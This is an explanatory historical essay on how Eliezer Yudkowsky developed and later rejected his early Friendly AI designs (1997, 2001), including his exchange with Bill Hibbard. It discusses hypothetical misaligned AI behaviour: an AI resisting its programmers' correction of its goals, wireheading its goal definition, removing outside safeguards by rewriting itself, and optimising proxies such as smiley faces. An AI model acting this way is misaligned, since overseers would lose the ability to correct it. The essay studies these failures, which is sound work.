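# How the originators of Friendly AI repudiated their early designs

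## Friendly AI and the design of 2001

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an artificial intelligence that acts benevolently, and for the study of how to build one. Yudkowsky, an American writer and self-taught AI theorist, drew up his first plans for an artificial mind as a teenager in the late 1990s. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, formed around his work in 2000 and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The old name refers to the technological singularity, the point at which minds smarter than humans emerge and begin to shape events. A superintelligence is a mind far beyond the human level.

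Yudkowsky later rejected two of his own early accounts of what goals an AI should have. His 1997 goal system gave the machine no human values and relied on it to discover what is worth doing. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) made benevolence the machine's only ultimate goal and added mechanisms for correcting mistakes about that goal.

### The 1997 goal system

Yudkowsky wrote about the 1997 goal system eleven years later, in a series of blog essays. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* covers the original argument, and *That Tiny Note of Discord* covers the first doubt about it. He posted them on 19 and 23 September 2008, according to the index at GreaterWrong (2008), and the site Read the Sequences has later edited versions. He warns that he reconstructed the argument from memory and could not bear to reread what he had written at the time.

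The young Yudkowsky began his argument by asking whether life has any meaning. He answered that he did not know, but argued that this made no difference to what he should do. The essay uses no symbols, but the argument can be written with them. Let p be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and let U be the value of an outcome if so. If nothing matters, every outcome has a value of zero. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Building a superintelligence then has an expected utility of p × U(build) + (1 − p) × 0, and not building one has p × U(not build) + (1 − p) × 0. The last term is the same in both sums, so it doesn't affect the comparison. One may therefore act as if life had a meaning without knowing what it is. Since humans had argued about the question for millennia and got nowhere, he concluded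 that the sensible thing was to build a mind that could settle it.

The young Yudkowsky also used this reasoning to dismiss the fear that a superintelligence would kill everyone. He argued that anyone who raised this fear must think either that killing everyone is right, so there is nothing to object to, or that no action is right, so building the machine cannot be wrong.

He knew the standard philosophical objection that one can't derive an "ought" from pure logic, because an "ought" follows only from another "ought". He replied that the same reasoning would show that nothing exists, since a real thing comes only from another real thing. He grouped morality with consciousness and existence as three "hard problems" that were probably linked, probably beyond human concepts, and perhaps in need of new physics. He saw this as another reason to hand the work to a superintelligence. He was also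 in a hurry, because he feared that weapons built with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might arrive before superintelligence did.

By 2008 Yudkowsky thought the argument had more flaws than he could count, and he named two. The first was that the zero was arbitrary, since the extra term would cancel just as well if every outcome were worth 100. He had been treating utility as a kind of substance that a meaningless life lacks, when a utility function only expresses how outcomes compare. The second and more serious flaw was that he had assumed, without noticing, that "right" means whatever would compel any mind to act, so that a machine which worked out what is right would have to do it.

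The philosopher Nick Bostrom had objected that a mind might recognise what is good without caring about it, as some very intelligent people are wicked. He wanted designers to give a superintelligence strong moral drives and link them to a moral system that values human survival highly. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in a letter of 6 December that this was "exactly the wrong answer", and that programmers should make the AI seek correct answers rather than give it their own. He asked how Bostrom would define "human", and warned that an overly rigid definition might keep people alive for ever while forbidding them to move their minds into computers, or even to relieve their own boredom. He argued that errors in the first formulation would either cancel out or grow, and that if they grew, nobody could say where the AI would end up. Bostrom also wanted to make sure that the machines would be kind to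 people, and Yudkowsky answered that making sure of it would be immoral.

The letter confirms the 2008 essays on the main point. At nineteen, Yudkowsky expected correct reasoning about morality to bind a superintelligence, and he opposed building in human values. The letter also shows that he was less certain than the essays suggest. He conceded that there would be "a REAL problem" if morality did not bind such minds, and he saw no way to find out except by trying. Much of his case against Bostrom does not depend on any theory of what "right" means. It rests on an engineer's worry that people will write their values down badly, which became a main premise of the 2001 design.

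### The doubt of 2000

In 2000 Yudkowsky still believed he had shown that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. If so, nobody could legitimately object to the project. Then, as he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that even if life had no meaning, some people might want an AI to do particular things, such as not kill them.

By Yudkowsky's own premises, if life has no meaning then nothing is right, including respecting those people's wishes. But he also considered the present effects of those wishes, which gave people a motive to oppose his project and support a rival that promised to respect them. That conflict would get in the way even if life did have a meaning. He had Brian Atkins in mind too, the institute's startup funder, who would probably prefer not to die whether or not life has a meaning. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to be paying for something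 other than what he believed he was paying for.

So he set out to specify a "fallback morality", a set of values to write into the AI in case pure reason produced none. He thought his theory was sound and needed only this small fix. He later came to think that his motives hardly mattered compared with the fact that he now had to work out, in terms a programmer could use, how to put a morality into a machine. He did not abandon the old theory at once. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another 2008 essay, he recalls that in 2001 he still recommended Friendly AI just to be sure, and only later concluded that the 1997 goal system would have wiped out the human species.

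### What the 2001 design had to withstand

The institute launched version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001, after several drafts had circulated. In it, Yudkowsky defines Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans. He focused mainly on seed AI, which improves its own code and so may become far more capable than its first version. He thought a single seed AI would most likely go from modest beginnings to superintelligence very fast and gain nearly absolute physical power over the world. His worst case for planning was that this would take weeks or hours.

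The designer of such a machine can't rely on safeguards that require the AI to be too stupid to find a loophole, to believe something false, or to be restrainable. Some errors would also leave no chance to try again. Yudkowsky considers it prudent to assume, too, that the programmers will make fundamental philosophical errors, and most of the design is meant to cope with those errors.

The 2001 design is therefore not a list of moral rules. Later writers call it direct specification when programmers explicitly write an AI's values or rules into it, and indirect normativity when they give it a procedure for finding out what it should value. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2001 between Friendship content (which decisions are right), Friendship acquisition (how an AI learns to make them) and Friendship structure (what makes an AI want to learn them). He wrote that the field does not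 consist of "endless lists of proscriptions for hapless AIs to follow". His working idea of the content was volition-based Friendliness: do not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. But he treated this as a small part of the system that the AI might have to revise. He thought a machine with the right structure could repair mistaken content, but that in a badly structured machine a single programming error could be ruinous even if the content was correct.

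### One supergoal

The AI in the 2001 design chooses actions by predicting their results. In Yudkowsky's example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it 8.94, so the AI prefers A by 14.81. If some event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, E becomes a subgoal with a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If new information lowers the value of A so that the margin shrinks to 10.06, the value of E automatically falls to 8.35. A subgoal is in effect a belief that one thing leads to another, and has no value of its own.

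The chain has to end in a supergoal, which the AI values for its own sake. The 2001 design has exactly one supergoal, Friendliness. Yudkowsky insists that Friendliness does not overrule the AI's other goals, because none of them is independent of it. The AI improves itself because a more capable Friendly AI can do more good, and it answers its users' requests because answering them is usually Friendly. A goal that leads to nothing Friendly never looks desirable to it. He contrasts this with a traffic controller whose ultimate good is smooth traffic. It might run over pedestrians to raise average speeds, without malice, because it had never considered that running people over is bad.

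Yudkowsky forbids programmers to make self-improvement a second supergoal with a high value, though they will often be tempted to take this short cut when they want the AI to concentrate on improving itself. Instead, they should work out why they want the AI to improve itself and give it that reason.

### Goals as hypotheses

A single fixed supergoal is dangerous because the programmers may describe it wrongly, and the AI would then resist correction. Yudkowsky explains why with the example of an AI with three supergoals whose programmers try to delete the third. The AI's future self will pursue all three goals if it stops them but only two if it lets them, so stopping them is better judged by its present goals.

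Yudkowsky's remedy is external reference semantics, in which the AI treats its written goals as an imperfect description of something outside itself that its programmers know about and were trying to convey. He describes three ways an AI might represent its aim. It might aim to satisfy whatever its concept of Friendliness currently contains, but then it could succeed by replacing the contents with something easy, a failure he calls wireheading. It might aim at the description itself ("fulfil requests, don't violate volitions"), but then it would resist its programmers' attempts to change the description. In the version he wants, the AI aims at the thing the description approximates, so it can treat the description as possibly wrong and accept corrections.

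What the programmers type is evidence about that thing. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new data, using 100,000 imaginary worlds. The AI starts out 90 per cent confident that an action X is Friendly, so X is Friendly in 90,000 of them. It expects the programmers to speak up about unFriendly actions and almost never to condemn Friendly ones. They therefore declare X unFriendly in 9,000 of the 10,000 worlds where it is unFriendly, and in only 9 of the 90,000 where it is Friendly. If the AI now reads "X is unFriendly" on its input, the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10 per cent to 9,000 ÷ 9,009, or 99.9 per cent. The statement is strong evidence because the programmers would so rarely type it by mistake. If they say nothing, the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises slightly, from 90 to about 95 per cent.

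Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular, since at first the AI trusts the programmers because they have told it that they are trustworthy. He thought the circularity harmless so long as the claim was true and the AI could test their statements against the world. He therefore held that the programmers must never exaggerate their confidence or lie to the AI. If it caught them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it might come to doubt nearly everything they had taught it.

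Uncertainty about the supergoal gives the AI a reason to ask questions. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. The AI does not know what the description is missing, but it can work out that losing contact with the programmers would make the description harder to correct. Yudkowsky hoped this would make the AI willing at least to let its makers correct it. Later writers call this corrigibility, a term that also covers willingness to be switched off. He warned that attaching probabilities to goals would not be enough, because if some signal could raise or lower those probabilities, the AI might come to treat the signal as its real goal.

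### Tracing goals to their causes

Yudkowsky expected the AI to ask eventually where its programmers got their ideas of what is Friendly. He wanted it to have an answer, because a machine that knows only their conclusions cannot tell the good ones from the bad. He used the term "shaper" for anything that helps produce a moral belief or alters another shaper. Examples include the conviction that people are moral equals and the deeper habit of demanding a reason before treating anyone differently. Shapers can count against one another. For example, a person who finds that a belief rests on a factual error, or spread because it appealed to hatred, has grounds to give it up.

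The AI is meant to learn the shapers as well as the conclusions, so that it can correct conclusions that rest on mistakes. In Yudkowsky's general description, a programmer says that A is moral, and the AI infers that this came from a sound principle B and a factual error C. It keeps B, replaces C with the true fact D, and works out the moral statement E that B and D support. Programmers often will not know all their own reasons, so the design includes the "anchor", a marker on a belief whose causes are partly unknown. The anchor directs the AI to look for those causes by questioning the programmers or by reasoning about how human minds work.

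Yudkowsky then takes this idea furthest in what he calls causal validity semantics. The AI regards its whole goal system, down to the code, as the product of a chain of physical causes that runs back through the programmers to human evolution and beyond. It can then evaluate whether each link did what it should have done. Causal validity semantics covers both external reference semantics and the tracing of shapers, and it also lets the AI treat its architecture as possibly mistaken.

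The AI judges changes to its own code by the same test as its other actions. Self-improvement is a subgoal, so a rewrite is desirable only if the AI predicts that the rewritten machine will serve Friendliness better. A rewrite that dropped Friendliness would fail this test. Yudkowsky concluded that no safeguard could work as an outside restraint, since a machine able to rewrite everything could remove it. The programmers would have to explain each safeguard so that the AI would understand its purpose and restore it if it were missing.

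### A mistyped goal

One of Yudkowsky's examples shows the parts working together. He imagines a traffic-control AI, which he notes is too crude to count as Friendly, whose supergoal is "Travelness". Its programmers enter a separate instruction for each of thousands of vehicles and never state a general rule. Each instruction is to get the vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour, except the one for vehicle 4,145, which specifies 39. Yudkowsky leaves the reason open, but it could be a typing error.

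An AI that takes its instructions as the definition of its goal has no error to notice, because the programmers typed 39 and that makes 39 the goal for that vehicle.

With external reference semantics, the AI may already have expected 40, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons why. If Travelness stays the same from day to day, a prediction of what the programmers will type is also a prediction about Travelness. If the contents of Travelness are coherent, one rule explains the earlier instructions far better than thousands of unrelated facts do. And if the AI considers how the instructions came about, it may infer that the programmers were applying a general rule about vehicles case by case, which makes the rule itself good evidence.

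An expectation of this kind is weak at first. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI has a 10 per cent belief that Travelness is stable and a 10 per cent belief that the programmers will say 40, which together give 1 per cent. That is enough to get the vehicle moving if the programmers are suddenly unavailable, but not to outweigh a plain instruction from people the AI trusts. If they say 39, the AI keeps to 40 only when they have almost no confidence in the 39 (0.001 per cent). So on this evidence alone, the AI can notice that 39 is odd but would still drive at 39.

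To do better, the AI has to consider what caused the instruction. The programmer had a sound general rule in mind, and a slip of the finger introduced the error. Yudkowsky says that the cause of a statement almost always takes priority over the statement, so the AI has grounds to prefer 40, and good grounds to check first. When the programmer replies that the figure should have been 40, the later statement overrides the earlier one, because the AI understands that people make mistakes and correct them. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has misread "love" as an order to turn the universe into copies of its programmer, but it asks before acting because it reasons that asking takes ten seconds and a mistake could obliterate the American Midwest.

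Yudkowsky did not expect a young AI to manage the middle of this sequence. He wrote that its guesses about the sources of human morality would probably be useless, and might still be useless when it first became able to improve itself rapidly. Until its guesses improved, the design would have to rely mostly on the checking.

### How sure the document is

Yudkowsky was very sure that artificial motives would differ from human ones. Retaliation, selfishness and resentment are products of evolution, and he saw no reason for them to appear in a designed mind. He devoted several pages to what an AI would do if someone punched it on the nose. A young AI might resolve not to stand there next time, or ask whether the punch served some purpose. To reinvent hitting back, it would need to understand hostility, something like game theory, and how a reputation affects other people's behaviour, which he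 called "an act of incredible genius". A superintelligence would know all about retaliation, but that knowledge would not give it a motive to retaliate. One section is titled "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity", and he joked that a programmer who began to think in terms of controlling the AI should lose his licence. He did think that minds bred by simulated evolution could easily turn out selfish, and he advised against breeding them.

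Yudkowsky was also confident about goal stability, meaning that an AI's goals stay the same, or change only as intended, while it rewrites itself. Friendliness had to survive drastic changes in intelligence and outlook, as well as faulty hardware and bugs, and he did not think "it will be that hard" to make it tolerate programming errors once the AI could write its own code. In the ideal case, he thought, the programmers' only real choice would be whether to make the AI Friendly, and every team that chose to do so would end up with the same AI. He also thought that an AI whose causal validity semantics were complete and properly aimed could correct any error, "no matter how horrifying". But the convergence needed some correct content to start from, and he was not sure that any amount of training would last if the first system to take off were stupid enough.

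The institute issued *Creating Friendly AI* as the background to its Guidelines on Friendly AI, a set of recommendations for AI developers. The guidelines included features that projects might need "in the near future" so that their systems could later become Friendly. According to its abstract, the paper describes the "design features and cognitive architecture required" for a benevolent AI. On the opening page, K. Eric Drexler, who wrote the nanotechnology book *Engines of Creation*, praises it for beginning to fill one of the greatest blanks in the picture of humanity's future. Yudkowsky asked for comments and advised builders to aim to succeed by so wide a margin that they could look back and say they had won easily. He also allowed that his whole approach might be wrong. A later researcher, he wrote, might produce a *Creating Friendlier AI* with a better design and an entirely different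 philosophy, and a truly perfect Friendly AI would be smart enough to rebuild itself along those lines.

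## The change of mind of 2002 and 2003

In late 2002, about eighteen months after publishing *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky concluded that his 1997 goal system would have killed everyone. He told the story in four blog essays in 2008: *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (24 September), *My Naturalistic Awakening* (25 September), *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (30 September) and *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (5 October).

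The account depends on his memory. He was confident about the important events but not about their order or even their years, and people who had been there had already corrected him once. Some of his mailing-list messages from 2000 to 2004 survive and can be used to check parts of the story.

### A theory built on the human mind

In 2002 the Singularity Institute released a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter on how general intelligence works, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002). In his announcement, he called it the institute's "shot" at a theory that everyone had been patiently waiting for. The chapter describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another, with five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky says he is biased against any search for a single essence of intelligence, and he blames that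 search for AI's past failures.

Much of the argument comes from evolutionary psychology. A complex organ needs many genes at once, so nearly every member of a species must carry all of them. If five genes for parts of the eye each occurred independently in 20 per cent of people, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Yudkowsky concludes that AI researchers should study the extensive mental machinery that all humans share, rather than the small differences that make one person cleverer than another.

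He did not mean to copy that machinery. He calls evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template", and he writes that humans are poor examples of minds in general. But he is wary of simplifying the human design, because the designer might leave out something important. For example, there is some evidence that the part of the brain that recognises faces also supports other kinds of fine visual expertise, so a designer who left it out of an early AI as a human peculiarity might lose more than face recognition.

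Emil Gilliam read the draft, pointed out that Yudkowsky's view of AI seemed very similar to his view of human intelligence, and asked whether Yudkowsky was keeping too close to the human pattern. Yudkowsky recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design" and replied that human engineers probably couldn't build one, because they wouldn't understand something so alien as they built it. By 2008 he regarded this reply as an excuse. He wrote that people who really understand how a thing works can usually rebuild it in almost any shape, while people who don't understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

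Gilliam's objection was fair. Yudkowsky had described the levels of human thought and had not proposed any others for the AI. In 2001 he had argued at length against one kind of anthropomorphism, the assumption that an AI would have human motives such as resentment. Now he was assuming that it would have a human architecture, while believing that he had given up anthropomorphism altogether. The objection therefore applies to the 2002 paper and to that belief, and only indirectly to the two goal systems. He later wrote that he no longer thought the paper's theory useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still considered it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

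### The optimization process

When Yudkowsky wrote the paper, he thought of intelligence and natural selection as opposites. An intelligent mind can look ahead and test things in imagination, while natural selection has no foresight and can only test them in reality. With only these two examples, he saw their differences and missed what they had in common.

A third example came from a science-fiction story that Yudkowsky never finished. Its plot involved a physical effect that worked across time and allowed only certain outcomes. If C had to happen, then B, which led to C, had to happen earlier, and so did A, which led to B. The effect did not think or evolve, but it forced events towards a particular result. From these three cases, he generalised to the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes.

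This struck him hard even though he had already written a book-length work about goals. His explanation is that the word "goal" makes people imagine an agent that wants something. They then ask whether the agent might judge some goals to be better than others, or realise that its goals are not what its programmers meant. These questions make little sense for the device in his story.

He came to picture an AI in a similar way. Information comes in through the senses, a model predicts what each action would lead to, a utility function ranks the results, and instructions go out to the motors. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but the standard one fits his description. The machine picks the action a with the highest expected utility, the sum of P(o|a) × U(o) over all outcomes o, where P(o|a) is the probability that a leads to o. Greater intelligence improves the estimates of P and the search for good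 actions but doesn't change U. Because U can be any function, the same machinery can steer towards any outcome.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had not been sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. Now he saw how one could. He also saw that the 1997 goal system, if it was coherent enough to do anything, would have turned everything it could ever reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He doesn't explain why, but presumably tools would be useful whatever the machine found to be worth doing, so it would keep making them while it looked for an answer, and if it never found one it would never stop.

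Yudkowsky aims this criticism at the 1997 goal system. Part of it also applies to the 2001 design, although he doesn't say so. He lists several ideas that don't translate to an optimization process, and one is an AI that realises its goals are not what its programmers meant, which is a fair description of external reference semantics. This doesn't rule out such an AI, but its designer would have to specify, as a computation, what it does with its programmers' statements instead of relying on the word "realise".

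Yudkowsky had already described one change of mind before 2002. In September 2000 he took part in a mailing-list thread headed "Why would AI want to be friendly?". In response to the idea that an AI would value diversity, he asked how such a goal would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code". He wrote that an AI would have the supergoal of being friendly to humans because its programmers had put it there. On 6 November, Yudkowsky (2000) admitted that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed that morality was objective. He said that he had got over this and could now put everything in terms of cause and effect.

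These messages fit badly with Yudkowsky's recollection that in 2001 he was still conceding points without saying outright that he had been wrong. By then he had admitted a serious mistake on a public list, and he held that an AI's goals come from its design. One reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought that most of the change had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said. Another, who had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms, did not see why the change was a big deal. The change in late 2002 looks smaller from outside than it felt to Yudkowsky. He went from thinking that the 1997 goal system might be fatal to being certain that it would be, and he now had a general reason.

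### Roko's objection

A reader using the name Roko objected in the comments on the same essay that not everything that deserves to be called a mind is an optimization process, and that his own mind was not. He took "optimization process" to mean an expected utility maximiser, and he had seen no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves tend to become one. He also thought it dangerous to commit to building one just because it is simple to describe mathematically, since human values might not fit into the formalism.

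When another reader asked for an example, Roko described a toy universe with two states, A and B. A program that produces A and then stops maximises a utility function that gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0, but a program that switches between A and B for ever maximises no such function. Someone replied that the second program maximises a function that gives the alternating sequence a value of 1 and everything else 0. Roko answered that he had meant functions that assign values to states of the world, not to whole histories. If histories count, every agent is trivially a utility maximiser, because one can always write a function that rewards exactly what the agent does. Others disagreed about whether this restriction was reasonable, and one pointed out that the standard theories do assign values to histories, since an experience such as pleasure takes time. Another supported Roko's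 conclusion on different grounds, because a mind might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no utility function can represent that.

Yudkowsky conceded that not all minds are good optimizers, that humans are "hacks", and that he did not regard humans as expected utility maximisers. He added that some problems of Friendly AI, such as preserving individual self-determination, are hard to express in terms of maximising expected utility. "Still, the insight is the insight," he wrote. These concessions do not undermine his verdict on the 1997 goal system, because it depends on what that design would have done rather than on what all minds are like. Roko's doubt about minds that rewrite themselves is more of a problem, since a seed AI is such a mind, and Yudkowsky's reply did not address it.

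### Friendliness as a precaution

Yudkowsky also criticised his 2001 reason for working on Friendly AI, which was "just to be sure". He had argued that if you didn't know whether an AI design would be Friendly, you should choose one that you knew would be. Even in 2002, he thought the 1997 plan might have worked.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he argues that this attitude made it easier for him to change his mind but also slowed him down. With Friendly AI as a contingency plan, he could doubt his old theory of morality without concluding that all was lost. He could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and later 20 per cent. But no single admission was large enough to make him reconsider the plans he had built on the theory, which called for any kind of superintelligence as fast as possible, by every available method. He dropped a 1999 proposal for an open-source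 project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he still believed in sharing everything openly and still intended the institute to start coding as soon as it had the money. He later thought he should have stopped and rethought everything from scratch.

This is a criticism of his attitude in 2001 and of the 1997 theory, which he was slow to give up. It is not an argument against the 2001 design, since people can produce a sound design for poor reasons. *Creating Friendly AI* also plans for the worst case, so it is less casual than "just to be sure" suggests.

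### Ready to write code

Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, which dates his realisation to late 2002, is mainly about the charge of overconfidence. He writes that he had previously argued for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake in order to keep moving, but had never really believed that the mistake could happen. He compares himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt. When he saw what the 1997 goal system would have done, he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his arguments were and even if his project was the best one available.

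He concluded that only one rule could have saved him while he was so ignorant, which was not to proceed until he positively knew it was safe. That meant saying he was not ready to write code. He found this hard partly because AI researchers gave credit for having code, or at least for being ready to write it once funded, and he had absorbed that attitude. He avoided telling himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also took no comfort in never having had code to run, since he had fully intended to write it.

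The older messages support him on this point. In September 2000, Yudkowsky told the same mailing list that one does not do "research" on making an AI friendly. "One gets it right the first time," he wrote, by designing an AI that is one's friend and so can be trusted to recover from its programmers' mistakes. In October 2001, he suggested that someone with longer-term plans try pretending that everything he did with his life had to be finished by 2008 to do any good.

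A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted another message, dated 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky said he would like organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence and offered his ideas to anyone who would spend at least $100 million a year on it. But he wrote that humanity was not paying enough attention to support such projects, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". (Moore's law is the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip.) The reader could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after his change of mind. Either way, he was still giving time pressure as a reason for working on AI around the time when, by his later account, he learned to stop.

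This fault lies in his attitude rather than in either goal system, though it affected both because he had been ready to build each one. His remedy also had critics. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in the comments that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer than the first powerful AI, so the cautious team would not finish first. Another reader answered this second point by saying that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that your plan leads somewhere good. On Legg's first point, the same reader granted that thinking about AI designs might produce a crucial insight, but wanted people to do it only to learn.

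### Technical standards

Yudkowsky had used Bayes' theorem in *Creating Friendly AI* to explain how an AI should weigh its programmers' statements. He writes in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* that he thought of it then as one neat tool among others, and did not believe that intelligence had mathematical laws. He changed his mind after reading *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes would solve a problem in several legitimate ways and get the same answer each time. When other people had reached different answers, he would find their mistake.

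Yudkowsky compared this with the plans for Friendliness that he heard from other people who wanted to build AI. The plans all differed, and people often made them up on the spot when he asked. They would say that they didn't see why a plan would fail, which he took only as a sign of how little they knew about the problem. He realised that his own ideas had been no better founded. From then on he would accept a design only if he understood the problem deeply enough to see that nothing else could work. None of his old theories came close, so he "threw them out the window" and took up probability theory and decision theory, which he hoped to extend to minds that modify themselves.

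Here he does seem to include the 2001 design, though he doesn't name it. If he threw out all his old theories, he must also have thrown out external reference semantics and the rest of the design. But he doesn't identify any mechanism in it that would have failed. He objects that he had adopted the ideas because they seemed good, without being able to show that they were right.

Yudkowsky could not remember whether he read Jaynes before or after the realisation of late 2002. He did recall that Gilliam had bought him *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a collection of research on errors in human reasoning, because Gilliam was annoyed that he read only what was online. In the comments on *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Gilliam dates that annoyance to 2002–2003 and adds, as a correction, that he had never read the book himself. So Yudkowsky was probably still early in his study of this area around the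 time he changed his mind.

### The exchange with Hibbard

*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) attacked both the institute's guidelines and the 2001 design in *Creating Friendly AI*. Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and had written a book on safe AI, posted the critique on 9 May 2003 to two mailing lists, including SL4, where Yudkowsky's circle discussed the singularity. Yudkowsky (2003) replied publicly the next day.

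Hibbard first said that he expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs and to give them values such as profit and military power. He thought only a strong public movement and a regulatory agency could prevent this. Yudkowsky answered that there was "nothing to fight over". Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that represented humanity, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would do anything "so small and mean" as use it for profit or power. Without that knowledge, people would be committing suicide, because the AI would not do what they thought they had told it to. He thought the danger was that people would destroy the world by accident.

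Yudkowsky held to this position for the rest of the month. On 26 May he challenged Hibbard to name a specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Hibbard replied that he was arguing from the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, not from confidence that he knew how to regulate it. He later wrote a draft regulation at the institute's request. On 29 May, Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and that people with too much faith in democracy lacked the humility "in the face of Nature" to survive the singularity. The wording is close to that of the 2008 essays, which supports his claim that he had already come to fear Nature. But he applied the lesson to Congress and was still very sure of his own political views. Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for the democratic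 process.

Hibbard's second point was that the guidelines depended on undefined terms. For example, they told the AI to learn from its programmers' intentions and to reject what was "mistaken", without saying exactly what these terms meant. Yudkowsky agreed, writing that "CFAI is confessedly incomplete." He said a working theory would have to use only things that physically exist, information the AI gets through its senses, and computations it knows how to perform. He found it alarming that he did not have the full specification and said he was working on it.

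Yudkowsky also conceded part of the third point. Hibbard argued that the AI would have to be superintelligent before it could work out what Friendliness was, because it would first have to know most humans well enough to distinguish what they all share from their variations and individual personalities. The design did not specify precisely what values should guide it until then. Yudkowsky accepted that the theory was unfinished without a specification of how to teach the AI. He didn't think that a young Friendly AI should act in the real world at all, and if it had to, he would trust a programmer's judgement over the machine's. Hibbard agreed on 11 May that young AIs should have limited powers, but noted that this one would need access to large numbers of people to learn what they had in common.

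Yudkowsky did not concede the fourth point. Hibbard thought that intelligence needed sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward and punishment, as well as Bayesian reasoning. Yudkowsky replied that both emerged from Bayesian reasoning and that non-Bayesian reasoning seemed to be mathematically impossible, though he said he could be wrong. Hibbard said that this missed his point. His complaint was that the institute had treated parts of intelligence as safety features, and he had not claimed that any reasoning was non-Bayesian. For example, the guidelines required the AI to model the causes that had led to its own creation, which he thought any sufficiently intelligent mind would do anyway.

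The reply of 10 May provides a dated check on the 2008 account. By then Yudkowsky was treating probability theory as a law, and he referred Hibbard to an online archive of Jaynes's work, so his "Bayesian enlightenment" had probably already begun. He was also asking for a theory in purely physical terms, as one would expect after the insight about optimization processes. He had lost faith in guidelines too, saying that no set he could write would make a project safe unless the researchers understood the subject well enough to have written it themselves.

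But he still drew on his old theories. He cited *Creating Friendly AI* on how reinforcement arises in a Bayesian system and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* on how fast an AI might improve itself. He still described a Friendly AI as "a real mind in the humane frame of reference" that would understand moral failure and moral improvement as well as humans do, and he called the art of making one a "high and beautiful sorcery". He says he had seen through that kind of language in late 2002. He also defended the idea that an AI should be able to grow morally, by a method fair to the whole species, and the following year he developed it into coherent extrapolated volition.

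The two rejections probably came at different times. Yudkowsky may well have rejected the 1997 goal system for good in late 2002, as he says, and nothing in the exchange contradicts this. Six months later, he was still trying to complete the 2001 design. Either he called his "full stop" after May 2003, or in 2008 he remembered a change that had taken many months as a single decision. By May 2004 he was certainly less confident. In a chat log that a list member signing as mq discussed on SL4, Yudkowsky refers to an AI as "the optimization process" and says that he is not satisfied with his grip on the problem, and that he knows of specific parts where it is slipping.

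### From mannequins to smiley faces

Yudkowsky also used his new way of thinking to criticise Hibbard's proposal. Hibbard wanted to give an AI simple initial values based on human happiness, which experts would train it to recognise from facial expressions, voices and body language. He compared this with a baby, whose love for its mother begins with warmth and milk and grows richer as it learns. In a message of 29 May 2003, which Hibbard quoted the next day, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy these values by drugging people or by making "quintillions" of tiny mannequins. He argued that the plan would appear to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace humans with mannequins. Hibbard replied that intelligence is essentially a matter of having a model of the world with which to predict long-term effects.

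Yudkowsky returned to the argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter he circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008. This time Hibbard's AI fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected on 7 June that Yudkowsky had given specific examples without demonstrating a general problem. In another reply, which Yudkowsky quotes in his essay *Magical Categories*, Hibbard argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than people do and would not mistake a tiny picture for a face.

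However, if an AI is an optimization process, it could know that the smiley faces are not people and still produce them, if its utility function gives them a high value. Hibbard's better recognition system would help only if it were part of that function and correctly classified objects that nobody had thought to include in its training. But Hibbard was right that the smiley faces show only how a bad measure of happiness could fail, not that every measure learned from examples would be bad.

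In the chapter, Yudkowsky restated several lessons from his own mistakes as advice to others. He began with overconfidence, writing that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. He also warned against assuming that a powerful AI will do something just because it could, and wrote that making software do what its programmers mean is a major technical challenge.

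## Coherent extrapolated volition, the replacement of 2004

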